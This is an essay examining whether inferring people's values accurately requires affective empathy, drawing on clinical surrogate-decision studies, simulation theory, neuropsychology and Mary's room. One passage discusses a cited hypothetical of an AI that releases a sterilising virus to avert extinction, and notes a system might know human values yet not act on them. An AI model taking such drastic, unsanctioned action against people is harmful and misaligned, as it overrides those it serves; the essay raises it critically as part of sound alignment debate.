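# Does inferring human values accurately require something like affective empathy?

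## What would it mean for value inference to require affective empathy?

Value inference means working out what someone cares about from what they say, what they choose and how they look while saying it. People often do this partly by feeling. When a friend describes a job offer abroad with dread, the listener may feel a little of that dread too, and it then seems obvious how much her home town means to her. Psychologists call this sharing of feeling affective empathy. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how far understanding depends on it. The dispute now has a practical side because AI developers build systems that use people's choices, ratings and words to estimate what they want (called preference learning), and those systems may feel nothing.

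Suppose a nurse asks an 84-year-old man with kidney failure whether he wants to continue dialysis, and he says "I'm fine." His doctor remembers that he stopped asking about his garden a month ago, and that he once described his brother's last two years on machines as two years too many. She concludes that he wants to stop. She is right, though she feels nothing in particular. His son feels his father's fear so strongly that his own hands shake, but he mistakes it for a wish to stay alive no matter what. A volunteer who met the man that morning wants very much for things to go well for him but has no idea what that would involve.

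Knowing what someone wants, feeling it with them and caring about them usually occur together in one person, so people easily mistake them for one thing. Hospitals need to know what patients want, but often don't. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. When a patient can no longer decide, relatives or other surrogates commonly follow a rule of substituted judgement, which *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes as trying to decide as the patient would have decided. This rule requires surrogates to judge correctly what the patient would have chosen. They don't have to feel anything to do that, unless feeling turns out to be the only way to get the answer right.

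### Knowing, feeling and caring

The doctor has *cognitive empathy*, meaning she correctly works out what another person thinks, feels or wants. Philosophers use the term "mindreading" for attributing mental states to others in general. They disagree about whether people do this by using their own minds to simulate the other person's or by applying general knowledge of how minds work.

*Affective empathy* is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. Two passengers frightened by the same lurch of a plane are not empathising with each other, because the lurch caused both their fears. *Empathy* (Cuff, Brown and colleagues, 2014), a review of forty-three definitions, adds that the empathiser knows where the feeling came from. Someone who catches a mood without noticing that it started in somebody else is experiencing emotional contagion.

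The volunteer has *empathic concern*, which is being moved to want another person's good. Cuff and colleagues call it sympathy, and borrow a distinction between feeling *as* the other person, which is affective empathy, and feeling *for* them, which is sympathy. If a friend is sad, affective empathy makes you sad too, while sympathy makes you worry about them.

The word "feel" in these definitions also has two senses. *Felt experience* covers states that there is something it is like to be in, such as the hurt of a pain. A person who had never been afraid could know that someone else was afraid and still, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the worry, not know what that means from the inside. *Functional affect* covers internal states that have some of the effects of emotions, such as seizing attention or making one option repellent, whether or not they are felt. Engineers can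 build functional affect without settling whether the system has felt experience. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a computational model that simulates pain and copies aspects of the human mirror neuron system, the brain cells that respond both when someone acts and when they watch another person act. Such a model might have functional affect, but its design doesn't show that it feels pain.

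Researchers do not use these words consistently. Judith Hall and Rachel Schwartz, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reviewed more than 400 research articles on empathy from 2001 to 2017 and found that in almost half of them the definition did not fully match the measure. The affective score of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, one of the most common questionnaires, includes empathic concern, so a study that reports on "affective empathy" may have measured caring. In *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)*, Batchelder, Brosnan and Ashwin (2017) asked four researchers to sort 89 items from established questionnaires. Only 39 items were kept as clear measures of either cognitive or affective empathy.

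Questionnaires also record how empathic people think they are. Batchelder and colleagues describe a study in which patients with narcissistic personality disorder overrated their affective empathy relative to their performance on behavioural tasks, and underrated their cognitive empathy, which the tasks showed to be intact. One suggested explanation is that items beginning "I try to..." measure willingness rather than ability. Any finding about whether empathic people judge others better therefore depends heavily on how the study measured empathy.

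AI researchers have inherited this confusion about what "empathy" means. *SENSE-7* (2025), a scheme for recording how users perceive a chatbot's empathy, has a category for "affective understanding" that applies whether or not the system internally resonates with the user. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes artificial agents that have a functional substitute for empathic concern but don't share emotions. Both papers are about "empathy", but neither involves affective empathy in the sense used here.

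### Values, preferences and tonight's mood

A *value* is something a person cares about and would stand by on reflection, even if no choice ever reveals it. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. The man on dialysis may prefer stopping to continuing because he values running his own life, or because he values not letting his treatment take over his son's life. If a neighbour offers to do the driving, he may change his mind in the second case but not the first, and an observer who knows only his preference can't predict which will happen. A preference is therefore evidence of a value, but sometimes weak evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that people construct preferences out of their values and reasons, and criticises AI developers for treating preferences as an adequate picture of values.

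A passing emotion is even further from a value. The fear that the son catches from his father tonight may come from a value, such as wanting to see a grandchild born, or from a noise in the corridor. So there is no simple link between sharing someone's feelings and knowing their values. Affective empathy most directly conveys a person's present emotional state, and it takes more work to infer what that person would stand by next month.

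### What a judgement could be checked against

Judging one observer more accurate than another requires a standard to compare their judgements with. Psychologists mostly use the person's own report. Their standard measure, *empathic accuracy*, is how closely an observer's judgement of someone's thoughts or feelings matches what that person says they were. But a report such as "I'm fine" can be wrong, because people conceal things and also misread themselves. Cuff and colleagues point out that a target who cannot decipher their own emotional state makes the observer's task harder. The problem is worse for values. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the goals and values that people can put into words are "only the tip of the iceberg". If that is even roughly right, an observer could disagree with a sincere report and be correct.

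Predictions of a person's values could instead be checked against their later choices, which have consequences that statements lack. But Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, collects the standard reasons to distrust choices as evidence of values: people choose on bad information, adapt their wants to what their circumstances allow, and trade one value against another in ways that outsiders can't see. Preferences also change, so a prediction that was right when it was made can later look wrong. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients altered their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. And patients who have lost the capacity to decide never make the relevant choice. Most studies of surrogates, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, instead use hypothetical scenarios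 in which the patient says what they would want and the surrogate separately guesses.

The remaining standard is what the person would endorse after reflecting with enough information and time. It comes closest to the definition of a value but is the hardest to observe. Researchers can approximate it by giving people facts and time to think, then asking again. However, a healthy person reflecting on severe illness may still imagine it badly, and reflection may change the values it was supposed to uncover.

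Even with an agreed standard, a high score can mean little. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study with 200 patient–surrogate pairs and hypothetical strokes, surrogates predicted patients' choices with 76.5% raw agreement overall. In one scenario, a clot-dissolving drug against no treatment, they reached 96%. Yet 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug. A surrogate who had never met the patient and always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The usual correction for this is Cohen's kappa,

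$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the two sets of answers had the same proportions of "yes" and "no" but no connection with each other. Here $p_e$ is about 0.951, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18 before rounding. Perfect agreement would give 1 and no connection 0. That was the best of the four scenarios; the worst came out at −0.02. The surrogates knew what people generally want, and showed little insight into the particular person.

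The same problem arises for machines. Some ethicists propose training a language model on a patient's emails, posts and other digital traces to predict which treatment the patient would choose. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the traces contain real evidence of the patient's wishes, people can read that evidence directly, and if they don't, the model can at best predict what is typical of the population. Because this objection is about the evidence available, it would apply equally to a model that had full affective empathy.

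### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that understanding someone's values "requires" affective empathy may have any of the following in mind, and different findings would refute each.

- *Necessary in principle.* No mind of any kind could infer values accurately without affective empathy. One counterexample would be enough: a single judge, human or artificial, that shares no feelings and still gets people right, including people and situations unlike those it has met before. The hard part is showing that the judge really shares nothing.
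- *Necessary for humans.* Human beings have no other way of doing it, whatever might be true of machines. A successful AI system is beside the point here. Refutation takes people with little or no affective empathy who judge others' values as well as anyone. Such people would sink the in-principle claim at the same time. Psychopathy is the obvious place to look, though naming the emotion in a face is a much smaller feat than working out what someone values.
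- *Necessary for learning.* A mind must share feelings to acquire the skill and can then exercise it without them, as a pianist who once had to count aloud no longer does. Someone who lost affective empathy at fifty and went on judging well would leave this claim untouched. Only a judge who never had it counts against it. Language models are an awkward case, since they learn from text by people who did share feelings, and a defender can reply that the feeling took place in somebody else.
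- *Helpful, and no more than that.* Affective empathy improves accuracy, at least sometimes, but other routes exist. Researchers would have to give observers the same information, raise or lower how much they share the other person's feelings, and find no gain in accuracy across a good range of cases. A correlation would not settle it either way, because people who feel more may also look longer and ask more questions.

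Whether inferring values accurately requires affective empathy depends largely on whether the term means felt experience or only functional affect, that is, internal states that work somewhat as emotions do. The functional definition makes the in-principle claim much harder to refute, since a system that feels nothing might still have such states. It can also make the claim empty. If merely representing that the man is afraid counts as functional affect, then every accurate judge has affective empathy by definition. To keep the claim worth testing, the state must do more than label the fear correctly. It must also affect the observer as an emotion would, for instance by drawing attention or shifting priorities.

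### The case for empathy in AI, and a reply

In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, needs empathy. "All machines by default are psychopaths," they write. They imagine an AI that calculates a 60% chance of human extinction from population growth and releases a virus that sterilises half of the people who catch it. Most people, they suggest, would find this abhorrent by thinking about themselves and their families, without needing moral theory.

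The example doesn't specify whether the AI failed to predict how people would react to its virus, or predicted their reaction and released the virus anyway. Only the first would be a failure of inference, and most of what Gonier and colleagues say concerns the second. The minimum they name for moral judgement is cognitive empathy, which means understanding how an action will affect another person's emotional state. They come closer to a claim about accuracy when they suggest that the human brain joins its representation of a person to its representation of an emotion, and that this lets people model each other better. But this is a hypothesis about brains, and it would more readily support the claim that affective empathy helps with inferring values than the claim that it is necessary. Their proposed experiment doesn't test for shared feeling either, since a system with only cognitive empathy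 could get a perfect score. In the experiment, a person writes a true story about a hard moral choice, then writes it again in turns with a language model that has not seen the original. The model scores well if the joint version comes close to the original after few questions.

The opposite position appears most plainly in an exchange on the forum LessWrong. Berg (2021), in *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory*, urged alignment researchers to study how the brain produces both the understanding of other minds and affective empathy. In Berg's example, an observer watches someone open an empty fridge. The observer infers that the person is hungry and expected food, compares this with the empty shelves, and infers that the person is disappointed. Affective empathy comes only after this inference is complete. It determines how much of the disappointment the observer shares, which is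 some for a good friend and much less for the person who emptied the fridge the night before.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who comments under the name "evhub", had mentored Berg's project. Hubinger argued that an AI that learns to predict people well would very likely learn to understand their thoughts and feelings, because prediction requires it, but that affective empathy is "not something that's inherently necessary for predictive accuracy". Hubinger saw this as a reason to study affective empathy, since a system trained only to predict would not need to develop it. Berg agreed, as did the researcher Steven Byrnes, who had already remarked in the same thread that knowing what someone feels need not produce a matching feeling. For example, a person who is suffering and sees someone laughing at them understands the laughter but gets angry.

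Three people agreeing in a comment thread is not much evidence, and none of them offered an experiment. The argument also depends on the premise that an observer can represent a feeling well enough to predict from it without ever having had it, which a defender of empathy would dispute. Berg's sketch builds in this premise by putting the sharing of the feeling last, but in a real brain a shared feeling might well influence the next guess. Still, it is Hubinger's claim that bears on accuracy, and it is compatible with nearly everything that Gonier and colleagues fear. A system might know exactly what the man on dialysis wants and do nothing about it, but whether AI systems that know human values will act on them is a separate debate.

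## Do people understand others by simulating them or by theorising about them?

In Berg's fridge example, the observer works out that the other person is disappointed and only then shares the disappointment. Some philosophers think the order is often reversed. On their view, the observer's own mind first produces something like the other person's state, and the observer learns what the other person is feeling by noticing it. If this were the only way to read minds, a mind that couldn't produce the state couldn't infer it either. The idea comes from simulation theory, one side of a dispute about mindreading that has run since the 1980s. The other side, called theory-theory, holds that people understand each other by using a theory.

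### Two ways to work out what a patient wants

The man on dialysis says "I'm fine", doesn't mention the garden and makes a remark about his brother. How does his doctor conclude from this that he wants to stop dialysis?

Theory-theorists answer that the doctor applies general knowledge about minds, most of which she has never put into words. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) is the law of the practical syllogism: if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to do it. The doctor applies this law in reverse, looking for a desire and a belief that would have led the man to act as he did. If he wants to stop but believes that saying so would upset his son, that would explain why he said "I'm fine". She also knows that people who have watched a relative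 go through a treatment often dread it, and that people who don't want to see another spring stop planning for one. From all this she infers that he wants to stop. She doesn't have to imagine being him or use her own wishes as premises.

Theory-theorists disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and others think children build it up as scientists do, by forming and revising hypotheses. Other theory-theorists think much of it is innate.

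Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman thought that people could manage with much less knowledge. Gordon and Heal each published a founding paper of simulation theory in 1986, and Goldman took up the theory soon afterwards. On this view, the doctor already has a mind that turns beliefs and desires into decisions, so she can use it to simulate someone else's decisions. People don't need to store information about what makes others tick because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "we just do the ticking for them".

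Goldman's version has three stages. First, the doctor imagines being 84, wanting to run her own days, remembering a brother on his machines, and believing that dialysis will take up three days a week for as long as she lives. She feeds these pretend beliefs and desires into her own decision-making, which runs "off-line", meaning that the result doesn't make her do anything, and it produces a pretend decision to stop. Second, she looks inward and recognises the result as a decision to stop. Third, she attributes that decision to the man.

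To simulate the man, the doctor had to assume a desire to run her own days, but his desires were what she was trying to find out. Simulation predicts decisions from desires, whereas she needed to infer desires from decisions. Simulationists usually answer that she can use trial and error. She guesses a desire, simulates having it, and checks whether the result matches what the man does. If she imagines wanting to live as long as possible, she finds herself asking about the spring planting, but he hasn't asked about it. If she imagines wanting to stop without hurting her son, she finds herself saying "I'm fine". But she can't try every possible desire, and the obvious source of good guesses is general knowledge about what people like him tend to want. So simulation probably can't infer values without some help from theory, even if it contributes most of the inference.

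She also has to keep her own beliefs and desires out of the simulation, which simulation theorists call "quarantining" them. Suppose the doctor is 45 and has children at school, and would put up with far more than three days a week on a machine to see them grow up. If that wish enters the simulation, she will predict what she would want in his place. Simulation theorists think that people start by assuming that others are in the same state as themselves and adjust when they notice a difference. Adjusting takes effort, so they predict that people will often project their own preferences onto others, and they count the fact that people do this as evidence for the theory.

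Gordon and Heal would each tell the doctor's story differently. Gordon sees no need for the second stage. For him, the doctor imagines being the man, as an actor would, and considers the world from his point of view, rather than imagining herself in his position. To find out whether he believes that the treatment is failing, she asks, as him, whether it is failing. Heal limits simulation to steps of thought that make rational sense. Her example of something outside that limit is a drug's effect on someone's mind, which nobody can work out by reasoning from that person's beliefs. If toxins building up in the man's blood made him listless, the doctor needs medical knowledge, and she would be wrong to infer a wish from his silence about the garden.

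The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a kind of theorising. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I'll do when the wind blows, my answer depends on what I know about bridges, and Dennett saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that people are alike, so one person's decision-making can stand in for another's, while nothing in a person can stand in for a bridge. This seems right, and it implies that a machine that works nothing like a human mind would have to theorise about people, however good it became at predicting them.

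Most philosophers in the debate now think people understand others through some mixture of simulation and theorising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the consensus, and adds that the evidence doesn't yet establish what each contributes.

### Simulation without feeling

The doctor's simulation contained pretend beliefs, pretend desires and a pretend decision, but it didn't have to contain any fear. A chess player who works out an opponent's next move by imagining the board from the other side is also simulating, and needn't feel anything the opponent feels. Goldman calls this high-level simulation, which is usually conscious and voluntary and depends on imagination.

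Low-level simulation is automatic and usually unconscious, and it is the kind that resembles affective empathy. In the standard example, a 2003 experiment by Wicker and colleagues, people had their brains scanned while watching videos of disgusted faces and again while inhaling foul smells. The left anterior insula, a patch of cortex deep in the side of the brain, responded to both. According to *Both of Us Disgusted in My Insula*, Goldman took this as evidence that seeing the face directly triggers the observer's own disgust processes, without any pretending. It isn't clear that the observer feels anything, since the mirrored disgust only sometimes becomes conscious and may be purely functional affect.

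Simulation theorists would differ in how much they support the claim that understanding others requires affective empathy. Vittorio Gallese and colleagues come closest to supporting it, since they hold that an observer's mirrored disgust is itself a way of representing the other person's disgust. Goldman (2008), in *Mirroring, Mindreading, and Simulation*, rejects this and treats mirroring as only a cause of the judgement that the other person is disgusted. He also argues that much mindreading doesn't rely on mirroring. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, who also defend simulation theory, accept that people sometimes read minds without simulating anything. For example, if I know that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, I can infer that he is happy. Gordon argues that people must be able to imagine being in another's place to think of others as having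 minds, but a person could have that ability without sharing any feelings.

So affective empathy looks necessary only on the low-level accounts, and only for states that people mirror. Researchers have reported mirroring for states such as disgust, pain and touch, which are very different from a wish to stop dialysis.

### The argument from paired deficits

Wicker's experiment showed that a brain area responds both when people are disgusted and when they see disgust in others. It couldn't show that the response helps people recognise disgust, partly because nobody asked the participants to name the emotion. In a 2005 paper, *Simulationist models of face-based emotion recognition*, Goldman and the philosopher Chandra Sripada looked to people with brain damage for evidence that it does.

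If people recognise disgust in a face by producing a little disgust themselves, then someone who loses the capacity for disgust should also lose the ability to recognise it in faces, but should still recognise other emotions as before. A theory-theorist has no particular reason to expect this, because damage to the capacity for disgust needn't affect knowledge of what a disgusted face looks like. Goldman and Sripada argued that the two deficits occur together for three emotions, and that simulation best explains the pattern.

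The main patient studied for fear was SM, a woman with damage to both amygdalae, small structures deep in the temporal lobes that researchers have long linked to fear. She had great difficulty recognising fear in faces, and her own experience of fear was abnormal. NM, a second patient with damage to both amygdalae, had similar deficits.

Calder and colleagues (2000) and Adolphs and colleagues (2003) each described a patient with extensive damage to the insula, known as NK and B respectively. Both patients were poor at recognising disgust in faces but did better with other emotions. Their doctors and researchers also reported that the patients felt less disgust than other people.

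For anger, Lawrence and colleagues studied healthy volunteers rather than patients. They gave the volunteers a drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical messenger that animal studies had linked to aggression, and the volunteers became worse at recognising angry faces. Anger is the weakest of the three cases because the evidence about recognising it came from people, while most of the evidence about producing it came from animals.

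Goldman and Sripada then asked how an observer might get from a face to an emotion by simulation. They considered four models.

- *Generate-and-test.* The observer tries out an emotion, say disgust, and this starts to produce a disgusted expression in her own face. She compares it with the face in front of her, and attributes disgust if the two match. If they don't, she tries another emotion.
- *Reverse simulation.* The observer's facial muscles copy the face she sees, often too slightly for anyone to notice. Making the expression brings on a weak form of the emotion, which she classifies and attributes.
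- *Reverse simulation with an "as if" loop.* The muscles do nothing. The sight of the face activates the observer's representation of what it would feel like to make that expression, and this brings on the emotion.
- *Unmediated resonance.* The observer's own face plays no part, real or imagined. Seeing the expression directly activates the brain areas that underlie the same emotion in her.

All four models include the observer's own emotion, so paired deficits can't show which is right. Goldman later leaned towards unmediated resonance.

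### How well the argument holds up

The evidence that NK and B had lost their disgust is weak. Barlassina (2012), in *Simulation is not enough*, points out that the researchers never tested B's disgust and relied on everyday dealings with the patient. They tested NK with a verbal questionnaire, which measures what someone knows about disgust better than what they feel. Barlassina still thinks Goldman is right about faces, and finds better evidence in Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that gradually damages the brain, including the insula. In one study, people with Huntington's didn't respond normally to vomit-like smells or to ketchup mixed with yogurt, although their general sense of smell was no worse than the comparison group's and they rated pleasant smells and tastes normally. Several other studies found them poor at recognising disgust in faces. Among gene carriers who had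 no symptoms yet, those with a more shrunken insula recognised disgust less well.

It is less certain that these deficits are specific to disgust. NK also had trouble recognising surprise in emotional sounds and contempt in faces. Johnson and colleagues, in a 2007 study of 475 people not yet diagnosed with Huntington's, found that the decline extended to negative emotions in general. If the disease also makes fear, anger and sadness harder to recognise, the link with lost disgust is weaker evidence for simulation, since a general problem with difficult faces would produce the same result.

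Critics also cite patients with the relevant damage and no deficit. MK had a lesion much like NK's but recognised disgust normally, and two patients with damage to both amygdalae, EP and GP, recognised fear. These cases count against the idea that disgust is located in the insula or fear in the amygdala. They weaken the paired-deficits argument less than they seem to, because MK also felt disgust normally. Both abilities survived in that patient, as a simulation theorist would expect. To refute the pairing, a critic needs a patient who has lost an emotion but still recognises it in others.

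A more serious difficulty is that two abilities can fail together without either depending on the other. Goldman gives the example of damage to the fusiform gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, which can leave a person unable to recognise faces or see colours. This happens because the two abilities use neighbouring tissue, not because people recognise faces by their colour. In Huntington's the damage is widespread, and Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) note in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* that patients often have separate problems with vision and with planning, either of which could lower their scores.

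Researchers found an actual common cause of this kind for fear. In 2005 Adolphs and colleagues reported that SM didn't look at people's eyes unless someone told her to. Wide eyes are the most important sign of fear in a face but matter much less for other emotions, which explains why she had trouble with fear in particular. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally. The instruction presumably didn't restore her own fear. If it didn't, SM is close to the case critics need, someone who recognises an emotion she can't properly produce.

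A defender of affective empathy could fairly argue that SM's case gives their view some support. One function of fear is to direct attention to what matters. If functional affect means having internal states that work in this way, then SM had lost some of it and recognised fear less well as a result. But a single spoken instruction made up for the loss, so functional affect here seems useful for directing attention but replaceable by other means.

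### Disgust from a face and disgust from a scene

Barlassina's best evidence that people don't understand others by simulation alone also comes from Huntington's disease. Aviezer and colleagues (2009) showed faces to 21 people in the early stages of the disease and asked them to choose the right emotion from a list of six. As expected, they did badly with disgust. The researchers also showed them a picture of a man holding a pair of dirty underwear, with his face cut out. For this picture, the patients chose disgust about as often as healthy people did.

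The patients can't have recognised the man's disgust by mirroring it if their own disgust was impaired, and for the same reason they probably couldn't have imagined it vividly. Barlassina doubts that they covertly copied his posture, because disgust has no posture of its own. If the man were holding a pencil instead, he would just look like someone holding something carefully. The remaining explanation is that the patients used theory. They knew that dirty underwear disgusts people, saw that the man was holding some, and concluded that he was disgusted. Other tests suggest that they had this knowledge. In one, every patient classed a picture of a cockroach crawling over leftover pizza as disgusting, though they tended to call pictures of injuries sad or frightening.

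Barlassina therefore proposes a hybrid, in which people recognise disgust in faces by simulation and in scenes by theory. An observer who sees only the man's face learns that he is disgusted, but the scene also shows what disgusts him. That is much more useful for finding out what he cares about, and on this evidence people can learn it without sharing the feeling. Inferences from a scene can still be wrong. Barlassina imagines an Italian on a first trip abroad who sees insects on someone's plate in a restaurant and wrongly concludes that the diner is revolted.

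The evidence for the theory route has limits. The picture was about as obvious as it could be, and the patients only had to pick a word from a list. Most people with Huntington's also fall ill as adults, after many years of ordinary disgust, so they may have learned what disgusts people partly by feeling it themselves. Their success therefore counts against the claim that people need the feeling each time they make a judgement, but not against the claim that they need it to learn.

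Barlassina adds that if theory leaves out what an experience is like, these patients know that the man is in a state with certain causes and effects but have no idea what it is like to be him. This claim seems too strong, because the patients may well remember being disgusted. It would better fit someone who had never had the experience, such as a person born unable to feel pain.

### Faces that some people have never been able to make

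Three of the four models depend on the observer's ability to make the expression, or at least to represent making it. Moebius syndrome is a rare condition that causes severe or complete facial paralysis from birth. Someone who has never been able to smile or scowl has presumably never developed the brain's instructions for doing so. If recognising expressions quickly and accurately requires covert imitation, no such person should recognise them as well as other people do.

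Vannuscorps and colleagues tested 11 people with Moebius syndrome and 25 controls, all young and highly educated. Earlier studies had found some people with Moebius who recognised expressions normally, but defenders of imitation replied that the tests were too easy. So the researchers chose five hard ones. In the first two, participants named the emotion in a face that appeared for 150 milliseconds or for one second. In the third, they watched video clips in which the emotion was sometimes at only 40% of full strength. In the fourth, they judged states such as suspicion or scepticism from the eyes alone, and in the fifth, they separated real smiles from fake ones. Participants also did three comparison tasks, two on recognising who a face belongs to and one on hearing emotion in speech.

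Participants counted as normal if they met three criteria. They had to score no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the controls' average on each of the five expression tasks. They had to do no worse on those tasks, relative to the controls, than on the comparison tasks. They also had to confuse the same emotions with each other as the controls did, which the researchers took as a sign that they went about the tasks in the same way. Two of the 11 participants met all three criteria, including one of the most severely paralysed. Both could make a few tiny movements, but these were much the same whichever emotion they were trying to show, and the controls couldn't tell from videos which emotion was meant.

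The claim that efficient recognition requires imitation applies to everyone, so two people who managed without it are enough to refute it, even though they were a minority. They were the best two out of 11, so they might simply have been lucky, but they would have had to be lucky on five different tasks and in their pattern of mistakes as well.

The other nine did not meet the criteria, but that doesn't mean they were impaired. If scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of ordinary people fall below the 0.85 line on any one task. If the five scores were unrelated, only about a third of ordinary people would clear it on all five, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. The scores are surely related, so the real proportion is higher, but many people with mobile faces would still fail. Seven of the nine also did as badly or worse on recognising identity, on emotional speech, or on both, which suggests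 that the visual and other problems that often come with the syndrome explain part of the shortfall.

The other participants' difficulty could still come partly from their lack of imitation. Covertly copying faces may help most people somewhat, and the two successful participants may have developed unusually good vision to compensate. Vannuscorps and colleagues think this unlikely, because the two made the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else, but they accept that their results don't rule out a contribution from imitation in other people. The study therefore shows that imitation isn't necessary but leaves open whether it helps.

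It is also weaker evidence about feeling than it might seem. The participants couldn't move their faces, but nobody showed that they lacked emotions. They may have felt slight disgust whenever they saw a disgusted face. That would count against generate-and-test and reverse simulation, and probably against the "as if" loop too, since it is hard to see how someone could represent the feel of an expression they have never made. Goldman's preferred model, unmediated resonance, is unaffected because it doesn't involve the observer's face, and it is also the model closest to affective empathy.

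### From a face to a value

If Goldman and Sripada were right about everything, and nobody could recognise disgust in a face without producing some disgust themselves, then people would need a kind of affective empathy to name a few basic emotions from faces alone. This would be much weaker evidence that they need it to infer values.

People rarely have only a face to go on, and Saxe and Houlihan (2018), in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*, describe the information observers get from isolated expressions as ambiguous and noisy. They argue that people infer someone's specific emotion from how she is likely to see the situation, given her goals, beliefs and moral values. If so, observers often need some idea of what a person cares about before they can tell what she is feeling, which partly reverses the usual picture of inferring values from feelings.

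An emotion can also be good evidence of a value, once the observer knows what the emotion is about. But the observer learns that mostly from the situation and from what they know of the person's history. The dying man's son correctly read the fear in his father's face. To find out whether his father was afraid of dying or of another year on the machine, he would have had to remember what his father had said about his brother.

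## Can someone grasp how good or bad an experience is without having had it?

The Huntington's patients who recognised disgust from a scene may have learned what disgusts people by feeling disgust themselves in the past. Someone who had never felt disgust would have to learn this from others, and several philosophers doubt that others could teach them all of it. If they couldn't learn how much things matter to people, a judge that feels nothing would keep misjudging what people value, however much it learned about them.

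### Mary and the Martian

The best-known version of this doubt is about colour. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white monitor. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including how light from the sky affects the eye and nervous system and leads someone to say "The sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns something new, which is what it is like to see red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* explains that "physical" is very broad here. The facts Mary already knows include all the causes and effects of colour vision, and even the results of psychological experiments, as long as they can be stated without words for how colours look.

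Jackson used the story to argue that some facts aren't physical, but a small change turns it into an argument for empathy. Suppose Mary has never felt pain. She may know everything about the nerves and behaviour of people in pain, but she doesn't know how pain feels, and that feeling seems to be most of what makes pain bad. So it seems she can't know how bad pain is.

It isn't clear, though, that Mary would misjudge anyone. In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian without compassion or piety watching humans commemorate an armistice. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the Martian could predict everything the humans did, including every word they said, without ever experiencing what they felt. Whether such an outsider could also work out what humans want is a separate dispute. But if the Martian could predict what the mourners would say about their dead after long reflection,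 it would pass every test of accuracy that psychologists know how to set. It would still lack the mourners' experience, but that wouldn't make its judgements less accurate.

Having had an experience isn't enough to judge someone else's, either. In Martine Nida-Rümelin's version of the story, Marianna moves from a black-and-white room to one with abstract paintings and brightly coloured chairs, but no view of the sky. She now knows what it is like to see blue. Yet if someone shows her red, blue, green and yellow slides, she can't tell which one matches how the sky looks to other people, and she may guess red. Similarly, a doctor who has been in a lot of pain still needs evidence about which pain her patient has.

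Philosophers also disagree about what Mary learns when she sees the tomato. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed the ability hypothesis, which says she gains abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience but learns no new fact. Earl Conee thinks she becomes acquainted with a quality she could already have known every fact about. Many other philosophers think she acquires a new concept for a fact she already knew in other terms. On all three views, she already knew every fact about colour vision while in the room, so a judge who has never felt pain could know every fact about pain.

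The ability hypothesis still gives defenders of empathy some support. Lewis's 1983 list of abilities included predicting one's own behaviour "by imaginative experiments", which is the method simulation theorists think people use to understand each other. A Mary who had never felt pain couldn't imagine being in pain and notice what she then wanted to do, so she would have to rely on theory. Whether this made her predictions worse would depend on how good her theory was.

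People can also imagine some experiences they haven't had. Conee's example is Martha, who has never seen cherry red but has seen burgundy red and fire red. When she learns that cherry red is midway between them, she is skilled enough at visualising to imagine it. People who have had a broken wrist may be able to estimate how bad a broken ankle feels in a similar way. This works only if they have had a similar experience, and Mary, who has never seen any colour, hasn't.

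### Paul's argument about value

Mary doesn't know what an experience is like. L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) connects this kind of ignorance to value. Paul's main example is having a first child, but the book begins with becoming a vampire. As the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the argument, a person must know how good being a vampire would be for them to choose it rationally. That requires knowing what being a vampire is like, which they can know only if they have already been one. So nobody can rationally choose to become a vampire by working out how good it would be.

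The crucial step is the inference that someone who doesn't know what an experience is like doesn't know its value either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defends this step on the grounds that pain lowers the value of an experience and pleasure raises it, though it grants that moral and social factors may count too.

Some critics reply that people can know a good deal about an experience before they have it. Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has evidence about what being a parent is like. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can imagine being a parent by scaling up from babysitting. Paul answers that if such people really know enough, then parenthood isn't transformative for them. This answer makes the theory consistent with these cases, but it also limits the argument to experiences very unlike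 anything the person has had before.

Cath argues in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees. Perhaps only parents fully know what parenthood is like, and perhaps nobody can judge its value while knowing nothing about what it is like. But if Cath is right, Paul's conclusion wouldn't follow from these two claims, because partial knowledge might be enough to judge the value.

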